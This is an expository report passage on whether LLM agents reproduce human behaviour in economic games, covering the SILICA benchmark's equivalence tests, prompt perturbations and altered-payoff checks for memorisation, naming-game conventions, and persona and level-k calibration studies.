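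Agents do not always bring prices to their theoretical level. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) tested them in a double auction, where buyers and sellers make and accept offers. Their markets did not reliably reach the competitive equilibrium, the price at which supply matches demand, and were further from it than human markets. The explanation may be that each agent's prompt in the bubble experiment contains the number 14, while traders in a double auction of this kind have to discover the price by trading. Each of them knows only what the good is worth to them or what it costs them.

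## SILICA: twelve models tested against human results and reworded rules

Most of the experiments so far covered one or two games, and each had its own standard for calling agents humanlike. Bin Tareaf's benchmark, SILICA, which supplied some of the public goods results above, applies the same checks to several games. It compares agents with published human results, then changes how the games are presented, and finally changes the payoffs so that an agent repeating a published result would lose points. The tests began on 15 August 2026 and consisted of 9,115 runs of twelve models.

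### Five sets of games

| Game | Set-up | Published human result |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated prisoner's dilemma | Two agents, ten rounds | 20–50% cooperation on average |
| Public goods | Four agents, ten rounds, with or without punishment | 50% contributed in round 1, 15% in round 10 |
| Bargaining | Ultimatum, dictator and trust games, each played once | 40% offered, 28% given; 50% sent and 37% returned |
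| 11–20 request game | Two agents, played once | 17 is the most common request |
| Naming game | 24 agents choosing from ten names | The group always settles on one name |

In the trust game, one player sends money to another, who decides how much to return.

Seven of the models belong to Alibaba's Qwen series. The others are Gemma 2, Phi-3, Mistral, Llama 3.1 and R1-Distill, a model trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. All twelve are open-weight models with at most 32 billion parameters, small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. All the agents in a game ran on the same model.

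### What an equivalence test requires

An ordinary significance test checks whether there is strong evidence of a difference between two groups. If there isn't, the groups may be alike, or the data may be too few or too variable to reveal a difference. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) gives the example of two small groups whose heart rates do not differ significantly (p = 0.28). The data can't rule out a difference of more than 3 beats per minute, so it would be wrong to report that the groups have the same heart rate.

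An *equivalence test* requires positive evidence of similarity. The researcher first chooses a margin, the largest difference that would be too small to matter. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) gives advice on setting it beforehand. Two one-sided tests must then rule out a true difference larger than the margin in either direction. At the usual 5 per cent level, this requires the 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference to lie entirely within the margin.

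Bin Tareaf set the margin for public goods contributions at 10 percentage points. People contribute about 50 per cent in the first round, so a model's interval has to lie between 40 and 60 per cent to pass. A model with an interval of 38 to 66 per cent fails, although it does not differ significantly from people. One with an interval of 53 to 55 per cent passes because its difference from people is small, even though that difference is significant.

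The margins were 5 points for ultimatum offers and dictator gifts, and 7 for the trust game. The test treats the human average as exact. But ultimatum offers differ widely between societies, so a model that fails could still resemble some groups of people.

### Agreement at the start, not at the end

The table shows averages in per cent, except for the last column, which shows the distance from people's requests in the 11–20 game. Bold figures passed the equivalence test.

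| Model | Cooperation in the dilemma | Public goods, round 1 | Public goods, round 10 | Ultimatum offer | 11–20 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 95 | 15 | 0 | 49 | 0.062 |
| Qwen3 14B | 85 | **50** | 50 | 50 | 0.218 |
| Qwen3 8B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 22 | 0.576 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0 | 100 | 100 | 50 | 0.637 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 100 | **57** | 79 | **40** | 0.224 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100 | **40** | 48 | 60 | 0.166 |
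| Qwen1.5 7B | 7 | **50** | 89 | 50 | 0.224 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100 | **50** | 99 | 22 | 0.284 |
| Phi-3 mini | 83 | **53** | 79 | 49 | 0.305 |
| Mistral 7B | 100 | **54** | 78 | 51 | 0.218 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94 | **55** | 97 | 47 | 0.171 |
| R1-Distill 7B | 73 | – | – | 20 | – |
| *People* | *20–50* | *50* | *15* | *40* | *0* |

Eight of the eleven models with enough data matched people's first-round contributions, but no model matched their final-round contributions. One model matched people's average offer in the ultimatum game, and none matched how much people gave in the dictator game.

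The first-round agreement is limited evidence of human-like play, because half is an obvious amount to choose. Qwen3 14B contributed half in the first and last rounds of every run, so it passed the first test and failed the second, just as a program that always gave half would. Qwen2.5 7B passed, but was only just within the margin.

No model's cooperation rate in the dilemma fell within the human range, and none would if the range were extended to 60 per cent, the rate in one of Embrey and colleagues' games. The nearest models below and above it cooperated 7 and 73 per cent of the time. The simple learning program from Bin Tareaf's public goods comparison cooperated 42 per cent of the time, which is within the human range.

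In this version of the public goods game, agents could spend 1 point to take 3 away from another agent, up to a limit of 10 points spent on each. The option to punish usually makes people contribute more, but it lowered final-round contributions in four of the nine models for which Bin Tareaf could make the comparison, by as much as 53 per cent of the endowment. Models that spent more on punishment tended to have larger falls in contributions, with a rank correlation of −0.84.

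He concludes that groups of agents respond to punishment in the opposite way from people. That may be right, but agents might also punish more because contributions are falling. Checking what individual agents did in the round after they were punished would help settle this. Two models never bought punishment, and their contributions did not change. One was Qwen3 8B, whose agents always contributed everything in the ordinary game, so there was nobody to punish.

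### The 11–20 game again

In Gao and colleagues' experiment, most of the early-2024 models asked for 19 or 20, whereas people most often asked for 17. In his rerun, Bin Tareaf used the Wasserstein distance from the previous section, divided by 9, the width of the range from 11 to 20. Unlike Gao and colleagues' measure, this distance reflects how far apart two requests are.

Qwen3 32B scored 0.062, an average gap of about half a shekel and the closest match to a human distribution in SILICA. The other ten models with a score did worse than a program that always asks for 17, which would score 0.149 against the published human distribution. Qwen2.5 14B and Qwen1.5 7B both scored 0.224, exactly what a program that always asks for 19 would score.

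The distance fell steadily with size in the Qwen3 family, which Bin Tareaf describes as an improvement in strategic depth. But Qwen3 8B's score of 0.576 is what a program that always asks for 12 would get. The model probably misread the rules, as GPT-3.5 often did. If such low requests did reflect strategic reasoning, the smaller model would have reasoned more deeply than people, and the larger one would have become more humanlike by reasoning less.

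Qwen3 32B's close match also depended on the prompt. When Bin Tareaf changed the content of the instructions, the share of requests for 17 varied by up to 44 percentage points between versions, although each altered version had only two batches of 50 games.

Qwen3 32B also came closest to people's contributions in the final round of the public goods game, where it gave nothing and people gave 15 per cent. In the first round, however, it gave only 15 per cent, while most of the smaller models matched people's 50 per cent.

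### Changing the form and changing the content

A *perturbation* is a change in how a game is presented, made to test whether behaviour changes too. Some of SILICA's perturbations only reformat information the agents already have, such as by writing the history as a story instead of a table. Others change the content, for example by assigning a selfish persona or describing the two actions as "acting fairly" and "exploiting". Bin Tareaf changed one thing at a time and compared each altered version with the baseline.

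| Change | Type | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| List the two actions in the opposite order | Re-rendering | Cooperation fell by 58 points in Qwen3 14B and 40 in Llama 3.1 |
| Write the persona as a table, not a sentence | Re-rendering | Phi-3 groups went from agreeing on a name in 90% of runs to never agreeing |
| Assign a self-interested persona | Content | Cooperation fell from 100% to zero in Gemma 2 and Qwen3 8B |
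| Ask for step-by-step reasoning | Content | Cooperation fell by 99 points in Qwen3 8B |

Overall, changes of content significantly altered behaviour in 56 of 111 comparisons, and re-renderings did so in 8 of 71. Bin Tareaf considers sensitivity to content defensible, since an agent told to be selfish ought to play differently. But his content changes include asking for step-by-step reasoning and lowering the temperature, neither of which tells the agent anything new about the game. Some of the 56 changes in behaviour are therefore as hard to justify as a reaction to the order of a list.

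Some of the other 63 re-renderings may still have had an effect, even though their results were not significant. Each altered version of a repeated game had only ten runs, so the tests could miss moderate effects. However, the totals leave out comparisons in which every run gave the same result, which makes both proportions look higher.

The problem also affects larger models. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 on the prisoner's dilemma, varying the persona's format, the framing of the game and how the prompt presented the history. According to Bin Tareaf, it found that changing only the persona's format can move outcomes by tens of percentage points.

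### When rejecting pays 40 points

In an ordinary ultimatum game over 100 points, a responder who rejects an offer gets nothing, and people often reject offers below about a third. To test for contamination, Bin Tareaf changed the rules so that a responder who rejects gets 40 points. The responder now does better by refusing anything below 40. An agent that repeats the published human result would refuse only the lowest offers:

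| Offer | Agent that follows the payoffs | Agent that repeats the human result |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 20, 25 or 30 | Rejects | Rejects |
| 33 or 37 | Rejects | Accepts, losing 7 or 3 points |
| 40 | Either, since both pay 40 | Accepts |
| 45 or 50 | Accepts | Accepts |

Only offers between 30 and 40 separate the two. In the original runs, responders faced offers from another copy of the same model, and seven of nine models never made an offer in that range. Bin Tareaf therefore gave responders a fixed schedule of the nine offers in the table, under both the ordinary and the altered payoffs. He classified the models by their threshold, the point at which they stopped rejecting:

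| Response to the altered payoffs | Number of models |
|---|---|
| Threshold where the payoffs require it | 1 (R1-Distill) |
| Threshold moved partway towards it | 2 |
| Threshold moved the wrong way | 2 |
| Threshold unchanged | 3 |
| New threshold at the human value | 1 (Qwen3 32B) |
| No threshold | 3 |

R1-Distill rejected offers of 10 to 37 points more than 95 per cent of the time and accepted the rest. At the other extreme, Qwen3 8B accepted every offer under both sets of payoffs, even 10 points when it could have had 40.

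Qwen2.5 7B, one of the two "partway" models, may also have followed the payoffs fully, unless its choices at lower offers were erratic. Its threshold moved from 33 to 40. The correct value on this scale is 37, the highest offer worth refusing, but refusing 40 is just as good because the responder gets 40 either way.

Overall rejection rates would have hidden most of these differences. A responder that ignored the offers and rejected all nine would make the profitable choice for at least six of them, or 67 per cent, compared with 61 per cent for the typical model.

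Qwen3 32B is the clearest candidate for a memorised result. It had no threshold in the ordinary game, but with the new payoffs it rejected offers up to 30 and accepted offers of 33 and 37. Concern for the other player could also explain these choices. If rejection leaves the proposer with nothing, a responder who accepts 37 gets 3 points less than by rejecting, and the proposer gets 63 more. Nobody has reported how people play this version, so it is unclear whether they would accept 37 too.

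An altered dilemma gives stronger evidence of recall in the same model. Bin Tareaf changed the payoffs so that cooperating was better whatever the other player did. Qwen3 32B never defected in the first nine rounds but did so in 32 per cent of final rounds. Defecting at the end makes sense in the usual game, but here it only lost the model points. Three of ten models showed this pattern.

A model's ability to name the experiment when asked did not predict how it played. This supports the doubt about FAIRGAME's disguised dilemma, where the models recognised the game but may not have used that knowledge. However, *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) compared textbook versions of classic psychology experiments with versions built from invented content, and found one effect that appeared only when the prompt named the experiment and another that appeared with or without the name. The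 first result does not prove that the models recalled the experiment, since its name can hint at what participants are supposed to do.

Bin Tareaf presents these tests as the check Teo proposed for separating memory from calculation. They are a looser version, because SILICA alters famous games, whereas Teo asked for new ones absent from public training data.

### How a group settles on a name

In the *naming game*, the software repeatedly pairs two members of a group at random. Each picks a name from the same list, and both gain points if the names match and lose points otherwise. Players see only their own past interactions, so a name can spread only from pair to pair. Groups of people reliably settle on one name.

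Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran the game with groups of 24 agents on three Llama models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Agents gained 100 points for a match and lost 50 for a mismatch, and each saw its last five interactions. The prompt described a single partner and did not mention a group. Groups still settled on a shared name with all four models, and agreement also emerged in groups of 200.

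Some names won more often than others, even when individual agents had no initial preference. With the names Q and M, Llama 3.1 agents chose M 50.8 per cent of the time in their first interaction, indistinguishable from chance, but 56.3 per cent of the time in their third. This happened because the agents responded differently to mirror-image histories. After playing M against Q and then Q against M, an agent chose M next in 85 per cent of cases. After playing Q against M and then M against Q, it chose Q in only 45 per cent. M gained further as agents met others with more experience.

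The researchers also added agents that always used a rival name. In experiments with people, such a committed minority can overturn an established name once it makes up about a quarter of the group. With LLM agents, the share needed ranged from 2 per cent to 67 per cent, depending on the model and the name.

### Are the conventions memorised?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argued that the agents might be reproducing material about such games from their training data. They showed the rules to 14 models, ten times each, and asked what the set-up resembled. Most models identified it as a coordination game and identified repeating the same choice after a match as the best move. Many also predicted that the players would settle on one choice. On this view, the agents' agreement looks the same whether it comes from their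 interactions or from their training data.

Flint Ashery and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answered that an agent cannot learn from the literature which of ten equivalent names to choose. When they asked models how many opponents they faced, every answer was "one", so the models did not seem to recognise that the experiment was about groups. If each pair kept the first name that worked, different pairs would settle on different names and the group might never agree. They also argued that agents following a memorised script would not give up an established name under pressure from a minority.

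These replies are stronger against the claim that the agents memorised an outcome than against the claim that they memorised a strategy. An agent that had learned to repeat a success and copy its partner after a failure would also follow a committed minority. The agents in the experiment behaved much like this. They repeated a successful name 99 per cent of the time and switched after a failure 97 per cent of the time. But that strategy treats all names alike, so it cannot explain why M beat Q. The asymmetry must come from the model, and it affects the group only because the agents interact.

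SILICA's version shows how easily an experiment can mislead on this question. Ten of its twelve models formed conventions, six of them within 50 interactions, the earliest point at which the software could detect one. Five of those six have full records, and in each the agents matched in all of the first twenty interactions, always on the first name in the list. Bin Tareaf initially concluded that the agents were retrieving an answer rather than negotiating.

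However, every agent had seen the ten names in the same order, and the software replaced unreadable replies with the first name. He then shuffled the list separately for each agent and replaced unreadable replies with a random name. The five models now needed 75 to 129 interactions, and Gemma 2 needed 250 instead of 130. Qwen2.5 7B agreed in only two of three runs and took 14 to 24 times as long as before. The agents had therefore negotiated to some extent, but the shared order had hidden it. The five models still settled on the same name as before, so they also shared a preference for the name itself.

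This correction does not undermine the original experiment, because Flint Ashery and colleagues had already shuffled the names for every agent and every interaction. They had also seen a shared preference decide the outcome, since the group always settled on A when agents could choose from the whole alphabet.

Later work suggests that agents can reach agreement without a payoff rule or a neutral starting point. *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (2026) removed the explicit rewards, and a group of 24 GPT-4o agents still agreed. This weakens the idea that agents agree only because they recognise the payoffs of a coordination game. It also qualifies the criticism in *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) that the conventions in the original experiment resulted largely from the points the researchers offered for matching.

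Group size also affects the outcome. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) measured how likely four models were to choose each of two words after every possible history, then used those probabilities to simulate much larger groups. Interaction could strengthen or reverse individual agents' preferences, or create a preference where they had none. Given "her" and "his", groups based on Qwen and Phi settled on "her", while those based on GPT-4o and Llama settled on "his", although single agents had nearly identical preferences. Above a certain size, groups that reached agreement always chose the same word. That size ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the words, so results can vary between runs of a small simulation even when a larger one would always end the same way.

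SILICA also tested committed minorities. Bin Tareaf could estimate the share needed for a group to switch in seven models, and none of the estimates fell within the human range of 21 to 25 per cent. Two models switched at 20 per cent and five at 30 per cent or more. The gap between 20 and 21 per cent means little, because one agent in a group of 24 is 4 per cent of the group.

### The certification ladder

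Bin Tareaf turns these results into a grade for each finding:

- *Exploratory*: the finding holds in at least one model under the standard prompt.
- *Robust*: it also keeps its direction in at least 80 per cent of the altered versions, in three or more model families, and the altered payoffs do not reverse it.
- *Transferable*: it also passes the equivalence test, and the records of play suggest the same mechanism as in people.

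No finding is transferable, and only the formation of conventions is robust. Everything else is exploratory, which is a low bar because one model in twelve is enough to meet it.

The one robust finding only just qualifies, because it met the 80 per cent requirement in exactly three families, and two of them, Qwen3 and Qwen2.5, come from the same company. The condition about altered payoffs is also poorly suited to this game. The altered naming game rewards agents for choosing different names, so if they still settled on one, they were ignoring the payoffs. In the ultimatum game, ignoring the altered payoffs would count as a sign of memorisation.

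Bin Tareaf published his margins and analysis plan about three hours before the first run, but the ladder was not part of that plan. He worked alone and released his code with the records of play, but no independent analyst checked the code. Several of the human results rest on a single experiment, and most come from students in Western countries.

A larger limitation is that all the models are small and none is close to the current frontier, so the counts are weak evidence of how the strongest models would play. R1-Distill, the only one trained to reason, completed only part of the benchmark, with 11 standard runs of the dilemma instead of 30 and as few as one run of some altered versions. Its success in the ultimatum test might come from its reasoning training or from something else about the model. Giving the same nine offers to several large reasoning models and to people would show whether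 such models typically follow the payoffs and whether doing so makes them more or less like human responders.

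## Attempts to make agents choose as people do

An agent fitted to human data may match that data because it learned how people choose, or only because it copied their answers. The fine-tuned GPT-4o in the 11–20 game could have done either, because it was tested on the same answers it was trained on. The four attempts below change only the prompt, so researchers can apply them to any model.

### Personas taken from real people

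In *Bias-Adjusted LLM Agents for Human-Like Decision-Making via Behavioral Economics*, Kitadai, Fukasawa and Nishino took their agents' personas from Econographics, a survey in which 1,000 Americans made choices for real money. The survey measured 21 behavioural traits, including altruism, patience, attitudes to risk, willingness to punish and dislike of having less than others.

Each of 1,000 agents received one respondent's scores on all 21 traits, and that person's age, gender, country and score on a short reasoning test. Copying each respondent's full profile keeps the traits in realistic combinations. If altruistic people tend to be trusting, for example, drawing each trait separately would produce too many altruistic agents with low trust. A shorter persona used six traits, one from each group of related traits.

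The agents played a one-shot ultimatum game over 100 coins. The table shows the Wasserstein distance, multiplied by 100, between their choices and those of people in an earlier experiment.

| Model | Role | No persona | 6 traits | 21 traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Proposer | 1.13 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Proposer | 1.25 | 1.08 | 1.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Proposer | 1.49 | 1.00 | 1.15 |
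| GPT-4o | Responder | 0.289 | 0.137 | 0.090 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Responder | 0.332 | 0.213 | 0.141 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Responder | 0.227 | 0.082 | 0.172 |

The better persona for each model reduced the distance by 58 to 69 per cent for responders but only 14 to 33 per cent for proposers. Responders without a persona accepted almost any offer above 20 coins, whereas those with a persona were more likely to accept as the offer grew, as people are.

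The responder's task is easier to describe with these traits than the proposer's. Telling an agent that it dislikes having less than others and is willing to punish is close to telling it to refuse a low offer, but few of the traits help a proposer predict what someone else will accept. With a persona, Gemini's proposers came closer to people's usual offer, but their offers did not become more varied. Nearly all of them offered 40 coins without a persona, and most offered 50 with one.

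Kitadai and colleagues set the temperature to zero, so agents with identical prompts gave nearly identical answers. Any persona that varied between agents might have improved on that. Giving agents invented scores in place of the real ones would show how much of the gain comes from the survey. The survey respondents were not the people who had played the ultimatum game, so nobody can check whether an agent chooses as its own respondent would.

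### Instructions tested on new games

Manning and Horton (2025), in *General Social Agents*, tested their agents on games that they had not used to fit the agents' instructions, because instructions that reproduce people's choices in one game may not work in another. For example, if people in a $20 dictator game give between $6 and $9, an agent told to give a random amount in that range will match them, but it can't follow that instruction when there is only $5 to divide. An agent told that it is self-interested but fair could play both games. Fitting the instructions to half the players and testing them on the other half would not reveal that the first instruction fails in the $5 game, because both halves played for $20.

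In one study, researchers wrote ten instructions for GPT-4o, most based on level-k reasoning, and had agents with each instruction play the 11–20 game. They then calculated which mixture of agents came closest to the choices of the 108 people in the original experiment. In the best mixture, 47 per cent of the agents varied between one and three steps of reasoning and 34 per cent between zero and five. Most of the rest picked low numbers at random or took the largest guaranteed amount.

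The same mixture then played the costless and cycle versions without refitting. The table shows the Kullback–Leibler divergence from people's choices, which is zero for a perfect match and rises steeply when agents rarely make a choice that is common among people.

| Version of the 11–20 game | Plain GPT-4o | Level-k mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Basic (used for fitting) | 2.7 | 0.3 |
| Costless | 0.93 | 0.15 |
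| Cycle | 0.95 | 0.28 |

For comparison, Manning and Horton fitted a mixture of agents that each always picked the same number. It matched people's choices in the basic game perfectly but did worse than plain GPT-4o on both variants. Agents playing historical figures barely fitted even the basic game, although the fitting procedure gave 89 per cent of the weight to Julius Caesar.

A further test used four new games with numbers from 1 to 10 or 1 to 7, which 955 people played online. The level-k mixture's divergence from their choices was 53 to 73 per cent lower than plain GPT-4o's. In two of the games, the mixture predicted these players' choices better than the choices of Arad and Rubinstein's original participants did.

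The largest test used a family of 883,320 games, created by varying the range of numbers, the size of the bonus and the rule for winning it. Manning and Horton analysed the choices of 4,249 people in 1,500 of these games, about three people per game. They drew the games at random, so the average result should hold for the whole family.

They compared predictions by the probability each gave to people's actual choices. The table shows the typical ratio of the level-k agents' probability to each alternative's.

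| Alternative prediction | Ratio in favour of the level-k agents |
|---|---|
| Plain GPT-4o | 1.54 |
| Cognitive hierarchy model | 1.48 |
| Nash equilibrium | 1.38 |
| All options equally likely | 1.22 |

The *cognitive hierarchy model* is related to level-k reasoning. Its level-0 players choose at random, and players at each higher level respond to a mixture of players from all lower levels. Manning and Horton took an average of 1.5 steps of reasoning from earlier research and did not tune it to these games. They added this comparison after registering their plan.

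These models were weak baselines. Dividing the ratios shows that treating all options as equally likely predicted people's choices about 1.2 times better than the cognitive hierarchy model and 1.1 times better than Nash equilibrium. The level-k agents predicted those choices only 22 per cent better than treating all options as equally likely.

Even so, people chose the agents' most probable option 24 per cent of the time, whereas a random guess would be right about 9 per cent of the time. The two results are compatible because the score penalises confident mistakes. Manning and Horton mixed the agents' predictions with 20 per cent random choice, so an option that no agent picked received only a fifth of the probability that random guessing would give it.

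The level-k agents also reasoned in writing before choosing, while plain GPT-4o apparently did not, so some of their advantage may come from that reasoning.

### Twelve published studies and four agent designs

*HumanStudy-Bench* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) turned 12 published studies into programs that agents could take part in. Four of the studies cover games that appear in this report, including the prisoner's dilemma, the guessing game and the ultimatum game. The others cover social psychology and biases in judgement. Ten models each took part with four agent designs, ranging from no persona to a full life story.

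They scored the agents in two ways. The *Probability Alignment Score* measures agreement of inference, which means whether the agents' data and the human data support the same conclusion about an effect. For each data set, let Λ be how many times more likely the data are if the effect exists than if it doesn't. The probability that the effect exists is then π = Λ/(1 + Λ), and the basic score is

π(human) × π(agent) + [1 − π(human)] × [1 − π(agent)]

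If an effect is 99 per cent likely given the human data and 13 per cent likely given the agents' data, the score is 0.99 × 0.13 + 0.01 × 0.87, or about 0.14. An effect in the wrong direction scores close to zero.

The *Effect Consistency Score* measures agreement of effect size. It multiplies the correlation ρ between human and agent effects by a penalty for having the wrong average or spread:

ρ × 2σ(a)σ(h) / [σ(a)² + σ(h)² + (μ(a) − μ(h))²]

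Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the agents' effects (a) and the human effects (h). If three human effects are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and the agents' effects are each twice as large, the correlation is 1 but the score is 0.36.

The highest inference score was 0.53, from Gemini 3 Flash when given demographic details. People repeating the studies would score close to 1. The highest effect-size score was 0.27, compared with an estimated 0.93 for people. Agents did worst on the games, where their inference scores averaged 0.34, compared with 0.46 in social psychology.

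These are the average inference scores for each design:

| What the prompt adds | Average over ten models |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.38 |
| An instruction to act as a human participant | 0.37 |
| The same, with age, gender and education | 0.42 |
| The same, with a life story | 0.42 |

In the scores published by Liu and colleagues, changing the model appears to cause larger swings than changing the design, although they conclude the opposite. The best and worst designs differed by 3 to 13 percentage points within a single model, while the best and worst models differed by 12 to 17 points with a single design. Across all 40 scores, the model accounts for about 60 per cent of the variation, the design for 16 per cent, and the combination of the two for the rest. Liu and colleagues may still be right that model size matters little, since Mistral Nemo, a small and fairly old model, has the highest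 average.

Adding demographic details to the instruction to act as a participant raised the effect-size score in six models and lowered it in four. The average rose only from 0.16 to 0.17, although individual models' scores changed by as much as 0.13. With or without these details, scores differed between models by more than 0.2.

Demographic details raised the inference score in nine of the ten models compared with no persona, but the average gain was 3 points. Rewording the prompts without changing their content could move a score by up to 9 points, so a small improvement from a new persona could be due to its phrasing.

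### Showing agents how a person played

Another approach is to put a real person's earlier choices in the prompt. Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha (2025), in *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy*, did this with an auction task in which the seller sets a minimum price before seeing any bids. If the top two bids are 60 and 30, the seller earns 45 with a minimum of 45 and 30 with a minimum of 20. With a minimum of 70, the item doesn't sell and the seller earns nothing.

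Forty people had each played 60 rounds. For each person, an agent received that person's demographic profile and first 30 rounds, then continued from there. The agents ran on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Computer-generated bids took the place of other players.

Feng and colleagues compared each agent's prices in the last 30 rounds with those of the person it was matched with. They used the *Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance*, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. Without examples, the distance averaged 0.62. It fell to 0.31 when agents were given examples and told to imitate the person. It fell to 0.40 when they were told to use the examples but maximise profit, even with an explanation of the best strategy.

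Imitation was less successful at making the agents' prices as varied as people's. The researchers measured variety in bits, where 2 bits corresponds to choosing evenly among four prices. Three-quarters of the people scored above 2 bits, and the most varied scored above 4, equivalent to 16 prices. Agents without examples rarely exceeded 1.2 bits, equivalent to two or three prices. Imitation roughly doubled the agents' scores but left them well below people's. Changing the temperature made almost no difference.

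A program that drew prices at random from the person's first 30 rounds would be a useful comparison. It would reproduce much of the variety in the person's prices without understanding the auction, so an agent would need to beat it to show that it had learned how the person chooses. The method also requires data from people who have already played the game, which limits its use for predicting the results of a new experiment.

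### Are calibrated agents good enough?

Henning and Camerer (2026), in *Synthetic AI Agents for Experimental Social Science*, argue that tuned agents can already help researchers run pilots and form hypotheses. They call the known flaws a "to-do list" and note that Manning and Horton's paper appeared within three months of Gao and colleagues' published warning about the same game. They also cite a study of 70 survey experiments in which GPT-4's answers correlated at 0.91 with people's.

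Their best argument is that the research still ends with an experiment on people, which will expose the mistake if agents wrongly predict an effect, before it becomes a published finding. But if agents wrongly predict no effect, the researcher may drop the idea without running the human experiment that would correct the error.

The evidence on choosing between ideas is also mixed. In HumanStudy-Bench, the correlation between agents' and people's effect sizes never exceeded 0.31, so the agents' results poorly predicted which effects would be largest in people. The survey experiments may have been easier to predict than the classic studies in this benchmark.

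Some pilot studies can use agents that don't choose as people do, since such agents can still reveal a missing instruction or a broken payoff calculation. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants*, had 12 social scientists rebuild familiar studies and run them with agents. They found this useful for understanding procedures and trying out new studies, but stressed that simulated results cannot replace human evidence.

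Li and Tao (2026), in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, argue that even convincing agents would not make a simulation of society reliable, because results also depend on what agents can see, when they act and which actions the rules reward. For example, if a social network changes how it ranks posts, the change affects people through what they see, so a simulation in which agents only exchange messages cannot represent it. The researcher would have to describe the change in the prompt, and might write in the very effect they were trying to discover. Similarly, announcing a new policy in every agent's prompt assumes that everyone has heard about it.

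One objection is that spelling out all these rules brings back the rigidity of older simulations. Li and Tao reply that leaving the rules out only hides the assumptions in the prompts and the order of turns. They recommend changing one part of the simulation at a time and reporting the full range of results.

Their argument applies least to laboratory games, where the rules already specify what players know, when they move and what they earn, but even there agents often choose differently from people. A simulation of a whole society can therefore go wrong because of its agents as well as its environment, and a good match with human choices in a laboratory game is evidence only about the agents.

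Teo takes the narrower position that agents are reliable substitutes for people only where people's choices stay close to standard theory. If that is right, agents add the least where they are most reliable, because researchers could use the theory to predict those choices instead.

### Does a correction carry over?

Manning and Horton provide the best evidence that a correction can carry over to another game, but their large test covered only one family of number games, each played once. They fitted a separate set of agents for games about sharing money. It is unknown whether the level-k mixture would help in a repeated dilemma, where players also have to respond to earlier rounds.

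The effects of fine-tuning may also carry over to cases outside the training. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) trained language models to revise their beliefs according to mathematical accounts of human bias. It reports gains on accounts not used in training, but it measures success against those accounts, not against people.

Corrections carry over less reliably to *another model*. The full set of 21 traits worked best for GPT-4o's responders, but with Gemini it produced choices more than twice as far from people's as six traits did. In HumanStudy-Bench, adding a life story to the demographic details raised Qwen3 Next 80B's inference score by 6 points and lowered Grok 4.1 Fast's by the same amount. Manning and Horton used only GPT-4o, so their result does not qualify for even the middle grade on SILICA's certification ladder,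 which requires three model families.

None of these experiments tested whether a correction still works in another language. There is reason to doubt it, since GPT-4 usually asked for 19 in the English version of the 11–20 game and 20 in the Chinese one. A direct test would be to translate both the game and the level-k instructions, keep the mixture fitted in English, and compare the agents with people playing in Chinese.
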